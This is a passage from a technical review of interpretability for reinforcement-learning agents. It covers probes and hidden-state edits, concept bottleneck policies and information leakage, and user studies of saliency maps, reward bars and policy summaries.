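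The agent's record of collisions is a more specific target for an edit. A linear classifier could detect from the agent's memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the last move had hit something, and it reached 96 per cent using just ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. When the agent hasn't hit anything, an experimenter could set those ten numbers to the values they usually take after a collision and see whether the agent turns away as if it had hit a wall.

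Decoding errors can also be informative. A decoder trained to predict the blind agent's future position made large errors when the agent later had to turn back from a dead end. The researchers point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not have entered the dead end if it had known about it. The decoder's prediction may therefore have reflected where the agent was heading at the time.

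### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made such an edit in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move may make the puzzle impossible. The agent has three convolutional LSTM layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board.

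Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The correct labels came from what the agent went on to do, so an accurate probe predicts the agent's behaviour, unlike an accurate BAMS map, which shows where things are.

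A probe could use only the 32 numbers stored for the square it was making a prediction about. With five possible answers, it had 160 parameters, too few to compute a plan itself. Probes that received the board instead of the hidden state did far worse. When the predictions for all squares were put together, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

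So far this shows that the hidden state contains a forecast of the agent's own moves. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector $w_k$ for some answer $k$ to the numbers $g$ at a square:

$$g'=g+w_k,\qquad w_k\cdot g'=w_k\cdot g+\|w_k\|^2.$$

The second equation shows that the edit always raises the probe's score for answer $k$, but the edit may not change the agent's moves. In the two-number example, the belief head's vector is $(0,1)$, and adding it would change only the report.

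The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector that pointed the agent or the box towards the long route, until it had made its first move in that direction. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over five sets of vectors.

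| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors worked much better, but the random ones did surprisingly well. With a mean of 27.8 and a standard deviation of 37.9 over five sets, at least one random set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it, and these levels have only one other route. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

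The edits might also act as a local veto on certain squares without changing any plan. But in some examples from Bush and colleagues, the decoded arrows switched to the long route after an edit, including on squares the researchers had not edited. They also found that the plans became decodable at about the same point in training as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time. That is only a correlation, but it fits the view that the agent uses these plans.

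The same test could be used on a policy with a built-in belief head. An experimenter could edit a BAMS agent's hidden state until its map placed the prey in the opposite corner, and see which way the agent went. The edit would need care, because it might also change other information in the hidden state. In the first example, if the two numbers usually agree, the belief head might learn to use a little of $h_1$ as well. An edit along the belief head's weight vector would then change $h_1$, and so the action, even though the action head never uses $h_2$.

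### Values computed from predictions

A designer can also build the dependence in, so that the action has to go through the report. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, did this for forecasts. People first choose features of the future that matter, such as how much an agent landing a spacecraft will use its main engine, or whether it will land safely. One network predicts the discounted total of each feature after each action, $\hat Q_F(s,a)$. A second network, $\hat C$, turns these predictions into the Q-value:

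$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big).$$

The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and has no other source of information about the state. Changing a prediction can therefore change the action, but changing $H$ cannot.

Errors in the Q-value train only $\hat C$. The prediction network learns from its own errors, so training for reward does not directly distort the forecasts. Lin and colleagues checked the forecasts against simulated runs of the policy and found little error by the end of training in all three of their environments.

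To explain a choice, they divide the difference between two Q-values among the features. Suppose there are two features and $\hat C$ multiplies them together. The better action has predictions of 3 and 2, and the worse one has 1 and 1, so the Q-values are 6 and 1. Integrated Gradients, applied along the straight line from the worse action's predictions to the better one's, gives the features average gradients of 1.5 and 2. Multiplying by the differences in the predictions gives

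$$1.5\times(3-1)+2\times(2-1)=3+2=5,$$

which is the whole difference. Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its parts add up in this way. But weights of 2.5 and 0 would also add up to 5 and give the first feature all the credit. Soundness fixes the total, and the choice of Integrated Gradients settles how to share it out.

Their most useful examples are mistakes the agent made. In Cartpole, with the cart near the right end of the track, the agent pushed left, and the explanation gave the danger of going over the edge as the reason. In the mirror-image state, with the cart near the left end, the agent pushed left again, which would take the cart off the track, and the explanation gave the angle of the pole as the reason. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was and needed more training there. A display trained only to show where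 the cart was could have been perfectly accurate in both states without revealing this problem.

Agents with this design did as well as ordinary DQNs in Cartpole and the landing task. In a strategy game built on *StarCraft II*, the version with 17 features won nearly every game. A network of the same shape that received no training on the features never learned to play, probably because 17 numbers were too few for it to learn a useful representation by itself.

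### Concept bottleneck policies

A *concept bottleneck* applies the same idea to the present. The network first predicts the values of named concepts, such as "an opponent is within range", and then uses those predictions to choose an action. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses this design for robots that play a game of tag in which defenders must stop attackers from reaching a goal. During training, a simulator supplies the true concept values. In some versions, the action layers also receive a set of unlabelled numbers, called a bypass.

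The concepts were whether an opponent was in range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the opponents' relative directions and distances. The table shows how often the defenders won in simulation.

| Version | Two against two | Three against three |
|---|---|---|
| All five concepts, no bypass | 83% | 74% |
| Three concepts, no bypass | 23% | 27% |
| Same three concepts, with bypass | 51% | 55% |
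| No concepts | 19% | 16% |

The three-concept versions lack direction and distance. Adding the bypass roughly doubled their win rate, so the better policy got much of the information it needed from numbers that no viewer could interpret. (The figures with the bypass average two training runs that differed widely.) The version with all five concepts has no such gap, but direction and distance are close to the raw observations, and learning that a tag player uses its opponents' positions doesn't explain much.

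Overriding the concepts changed behaviour in sensible ways. Forcing "in range" to be true made the agents much more likely to tag, and forcing the predicted strategy to "left" or "right" moved the defenders to that side. On real robots, the policy with all five concepts won only 25 per cent of its games, because its estimates of direction and distance were poor outside the simulator. When Zabounidis and colleagues fed in the correct values, its win rate rose to 95 per cent. The same correction did not help the policy with three concepts and a bypass, whose win rate went from 10 per cent to zero. There were only 20 games per policy, but the jump from 25 to 95 per cent is too large to be chance, and it shows that the five-concept policy's actions depended on the concept values.

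### How information leaks through a bottleneck

Even without a bypass, a concept value can carry more information than its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed every four and five from the data and trained one network to output the probabilities of two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones from those two probabilities alone. Both concepts are false for every remaining digit, so the accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent.

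The probabilities are never exactly zero. A nine may get a slightly higher score for "four" than a zero does because it looks more like a four, and the second network learns to use such differences. This is called *leakage*. In a policy, the display might show "in range" for both 0.97 and 0.99 while the action depends on the difference between them.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. For the digits that is 19 percentage points. Another definition compares how much a predicted concept $\hat C_i$ and the true concept $C_i$ reveal about the answer $Y$, with leakage present if

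$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses this for leakage about the task and distinguishes it from leakage between concepts, where one concept's value carries information about another.

In the digit experiment, the concept network had never been trained on odd and even. Training both parts together, as Zabounidis and colleagues do, rewards the network for leaking. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues had a model predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, with concepts for only the first two. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. The true values of the two concepts allow a score of at most 0.875, because the third number decides the answer whenever the first two disagree. The model scored 0.999 because its values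 for the two concepts also encoded information about the third number.

Several remedies help only in part:

- **Adding unlabelled numbers for whatever the concepts miss.** In the same experiment, the extra number did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named ones still leaked.
- **Removing correlations.** Zabounidis and colleagues do this, partially, between the concepts and the bypass. But if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $x$ determines $x^2$ completely.
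- **Rounding each concept to yes or no.** *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that leakage is then impossible by definition, provided that the concepts are trained separately from the task. This seems too strong. If the rounded "is a four" concept wrongly came out true for some nines and for no other digit, it would reveal that those digits were odd. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about the data.

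*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each component to predict its concept but lets it encode anything else. The paper adds a penalty on the distance between the component $z_j$ and a fixed value for its concept, which is 3 for true and −3 for false. This penalizes any variation in $z_j$ among the inputs for which the concept is true, and leaked information requires such variation.

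Leakage also makes corrections risky. If a model has learned to use the small differences, replacing 0.97 with 1 erases information it depends on, and accuracy can fall. In the simulated tag games, correcting all the concepts in the policies without a bypass raised the win rate from 83 to 84 per cent with two robots a side and from 74 to 80 per cent with three. This suggests that those policies did not rely much on leaked information, but the evidence is weak because the researchers corrected only the concepts that the network had got wrong. A more direct test would be to round every yes-or-no concept before the action layers and leave the trained network otherwise unchanged.

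### What a bottleneck costs

How much a bottleneck reduces performance depends mostly on whether its concepts cover the task. *Prism* (2026), which puts a bottleneck into agents that play Go, reports no measurable loss. Its agent won every game against the program GnuGo. When the researchers replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever one particular concept was active, in 15.4 per cent of positions, it won only 51.8 per cent of games. This shows that good moves matter in those positions, but random moves there would probably lower the win rate whatever the concept stood for.

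The weight on the concept loss matters too. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares PPO with a version that has a concept bottleneck. The two performed equally well when the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 or less. Performance dropped when $\lambda$ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in all but the simplest environment, because the concept loss overwhelmed the learning signal from the rewards.

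When the concepts leave out something the task needs, the designer has to accept either lower scores or a bypass that carries information the concepts don't name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that restricting such a model to its named concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In the tag game with two robots on each side, closing the bypass would have lowered the three-concept policy's score by 28 percentage points. Adding direction and distance to the concepts made the bypass unnecessary.

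## Do these explanations help people?

Few researchers have tested built-in attention maps on users, and even fewer seem to have tested belief maps. The closest evidence comes from studies of post hoc saliency maps and of reward breakdowns, which split a Q-value by type of reward. In most of these studies, saliency maps helped people little, and well-chosen examples of the agent's behaviour helped more.

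### Spotting a bad strategy

The most encouraging result for saliency maps came early. Greydanus and colleagues showed people videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to follow hint pixels at the top of the screen. At first, 67.7 per cent of participants thought this agent was using the ball. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7 per cent said it was attending to the hint pixels, and 58.1 per cent judged the other agent's strategy more robust.

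*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found no such benefit when people had to predict the moves of an agent playing Pac-Man. They predicted equally well with maps of the important objects and with plain screenshots. This may be because people already know that ghosts and pellets matter in Pac-Man, whereas few would guess that a Breakout agent is following a strip of dots.

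### Saliency maps against reward bars

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants at every step. They recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, which the researchers described as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". A second group saw reward bars, which show the gain or loss the agent predicts from each attack for six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

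At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did and the explanation. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the control group ($p=0.005$). Overall, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who did not ($p=0.012$), while the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant ($p=0.086$). The researchers conclude that people needed both displays to score significantly higher than the control group, but they do not report a direct comparison of both displays with reward bars alone, so the maps may have added little.

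The reward bars also exposed a fault. The agent expected penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked at random during training. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the reward bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 256. The comparable finding for saliency maps is much weaker. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the maps.

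No display consistently improved predictions, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than random guessing. On three other decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. Too much information seems to have been part of the problem, since the group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

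### Which moments to show

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked whether saliency maps add anything to a good selection of video clips. They trained three Pac-Man agents: one with the ordinary rewards, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being eaten by a ghost. Their 133 participants watched a short summary of each agent. For half of the participants, the summary showed random moments from play. For the other half, it showed varied moments in which the choice of action mattered most, as measured by the gap between the Q-values of the best action $a^0$ and the second-best $a^1$:

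$$I(s)=Q(s,a^0)-Q(s,a^1).$$

About half of the participants in each half saw the clips with saliency maps in green. Participants then selected the objects that mattered most to each agent. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player.

| Summary | Score for selecting objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
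| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing important moments clearly helped, but adding maps made no significant difference to either score. With random clips, the maps may even have lowered the object score. The researchers tested only for an increase and got $p=0.965$, so a test for a decrease would have given about 0.04. This is weak evidence because they ran many comparisons. With important moments, the maps seemed to improve participants' written descriptions of the strategies (2.13 against 1.50), but the difference was not quite significant ($p=0.088$).

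Most participants did not mention the saliency maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought widely spread highlights meant a good agent that considered more information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. Because of these results, a follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with reward breakdowns.

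### Guessing the agent's goal

An engineer may need to know an agent's goal as well as its next move. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They asked 100 people to pick the agent's goal from these four after seeing an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

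| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The forecast is a version of the group's earlier method for splitting expected reward by time step, so this is a rare user test of a display that shows an agent's predictions. The forecast worked mainly for the agent trained to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5 per cent of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30 per cent.

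With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map can only work if the objects that matter to the network for a given goal are the ones people think matter. The maps came from a method introduced in *Explain Your Move* (2019), which reports that people in chess studies found them more interpretable than earlier maps. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) says that people in those studies used the explanations to solve chess puzzles. A map can help with that by directing a player to the important pieces, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the program.

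### Satisfaction and understanding

In the goal study, how well participants said they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and they were often highly overconfident. When the explanations were sentences describing the next action, more confident participants were less accurate.

Ratings sometimes improve along with performance. In the Pac-Man study, showing important moments instead of random ones improved performance on the strategy task and raised satisfaction from 3.17 to 3.63 out of 5, while the saliency maps had no significant effect on satisfaction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also reports that its explanations of how agents' tasks depend on each other improved predictions and ratings. But a researcher who collects only ratings cannot know whether they reflect performance. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend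 measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as predict an action, identify a goal, say what change in the situation would alter the action, or complete a task together with the agent.

### Built-in attention maps

*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) tested the maps from Mott and colleagues' attention agent on 30 people. Participants watched videos from three games and said what each of the four attention heads was focusing on. No object got more than half the votes for any head. In Pong, between 32 and 43 per cent of participants, depending on the head, found it hard to tell what the head was focusing on. The Space Invaders maps were easier to read, with 46 per cent of participants linking one head to the aliens, another to the lasers and a third to the player. The BattleZone maps did poorly, but the agent had barely learned to play that game, so it may have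 had no sensible focus.

### Training attention to match people

Ji and colleagues propose a policy called Concept-PPO, whose attention learns to imitate human marks. People first label important objects in a set of game frames, and a separate network, the attention guider, learns to label new frames in the same way. The policy divides each frame into patches. It gives every patch a mask value and an attention weight for each named concept, such as "ball" or "opponent". With $m$ for the mask, $A$ for the attention weights and hats for the guider's labels, training adds the penalty

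$$\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}=\|m-\hat m\|^2+\lambda\|A-\hat A\|^2,$$

where the second term covers only the unmasked patches.

Concept-PPO scored about the same as ordinary PPO in Pong and higher in five other games, including Seaquest (770 against 438). Each score is an average over only five test episodes. Concept-PPO also has a different network design, so the gains may not come from the human marks.

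In the user study, more than 70 per cent of participants preferred Concept-PPO's maps to those of Mott and colleagues and to two kinds of saliency map. But the question defined the best map as one that highlights regions the participant agrees with and links them to the predefined concepts, which is what Concept-PPO had been trained to do. Before asking what the agent was focusing on, the researchers also told participants which concepts it had been trained to focus on. The study measured how well the maps matched people's expectations, but not whether the maps helped anyone predict what the agent would do.

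Ji and colleagues argue that the explanation is also faithful, because the logit for action $i$ is a weighted sum over concepts:

$$z_i=\sum_c\gamma_c\,\beta_{c,i},\qquad \gamma_c=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\alpha_{p,c}.$$

Here $\alpha_{p,c}$ is the attention weight between patch $p$ and concept $c$, $n$ is the number of patches, and $\beta_{c,i}$ is fixed after training. The action therefore depends on the total weight of each concept but not on where that weight falls, so shuffling the weights among the patches would leave every logit the same.

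This creates a problem in Pong, where the ball covers about the same number of patches wherever it is. If the attention matched the human marks perfectly, the totals would hardly change as the ball moved, and the agent would lack the information to position its paddle. Yet the agent scored 20.2 out of a possible 21. These equations therefore imply that the weights deviate from the marks in a way that encodes the ball's position, which is a form of leakage. A viewer who sees a correctly coloured ball would not learn how the agent uses it.

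### Human gaze and human decisions

Eye tracking is another source of data on human attention. In a 2021 study, Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that agents' saliency maps resembled human gaze more closely when the discount factor was 0.9 instead of the usual 0.99 (cited in Krauss and Yairi, 2025, *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*). Agents also failed more often when their maps diverged from human gaze. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that PPO agents' maps became more like human gaze during training as the agents' scores improved. These correlations do not show that human-like attention causes good play, since any competent player has to keep track of much the same objects.

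Krauss and Yairi tested this more directly by controlling what agents could see in six Atari games. They trained one network to select the features that best predict human players' actions, and another to predict where people had looked over the previous three seconds. They used each network's output to mask the features that new agents received. The table gives average scores on a scale where random play is 0 and an agent without a mask is 1.

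| Mask | Features kept | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| Features that predict human actions | 16% | 1.10 |
| The same mask inverted | 84% | 0.68 |
| Predicted human gaze | 16% | 0.52 |

The 10 per cent gain over plain agents is not statistically significant ($p=0.238$), but matching them with so few features is still notable. The gaze mask did significantly worse than the action-based mask ($p=0.0024$). People do not have to look at everything they use. In Space Invaders, the predicted gaze fell mostly on the aliens and not on the player's own cannon, which people can see out of the corner of their eye or remember. Krauss and Yairi note that gaze might help more as an extra input than as a hard mask.

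### Readable or faithful?

The goal study gives a good reason to train attention to resemble human attention. If people misread maps because they expect different objects to matter, an agent that relied on the expected objects would be easier to understand. Training on human marks might also keep an agent from relying on accidental cues, such as the hint pixels.

But this only works if the policy relies on the marked objects. Krauss and Yairi's action-based mask partly enforces this by setting the weakest features to zero before they reach the policy. A penalty on attention weights does not enforce it. Pruthi and colleagues' text classifiers kept using words that a similar penalty had removed from their maps. If someone had trained the Breakout agent's map to highlight the ball, participants would probably have found it more convincing and missed the hint pixels.

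To separate the two effects, a study would need agents whose real strategies are known. Researchers could train some Breakout agents to follow the hint pixels and others to follow the ball, each with and without attention guidance. They would then alter each object to confirm which one changes the agents' actions. Participants would see the agent's own map, the attention guider's labels for the same frame, or no map. They would predict what the agent will do if the ball moves or the hint pixels change, and rate their confidence and satisfaction separately.

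The guider's labels are a useful control because they look plausible but contain no information about the agent. If participants predict an agent no better with its own map than with these labels, they have learned nothing about that agent from the map. If they are also confidently wrong about the agents that follow hint pixels, the guidance has made the maps misleading. The condition with no map matters too, because guidance may make an agent act more like a person, which might make it easier to predict without any display.
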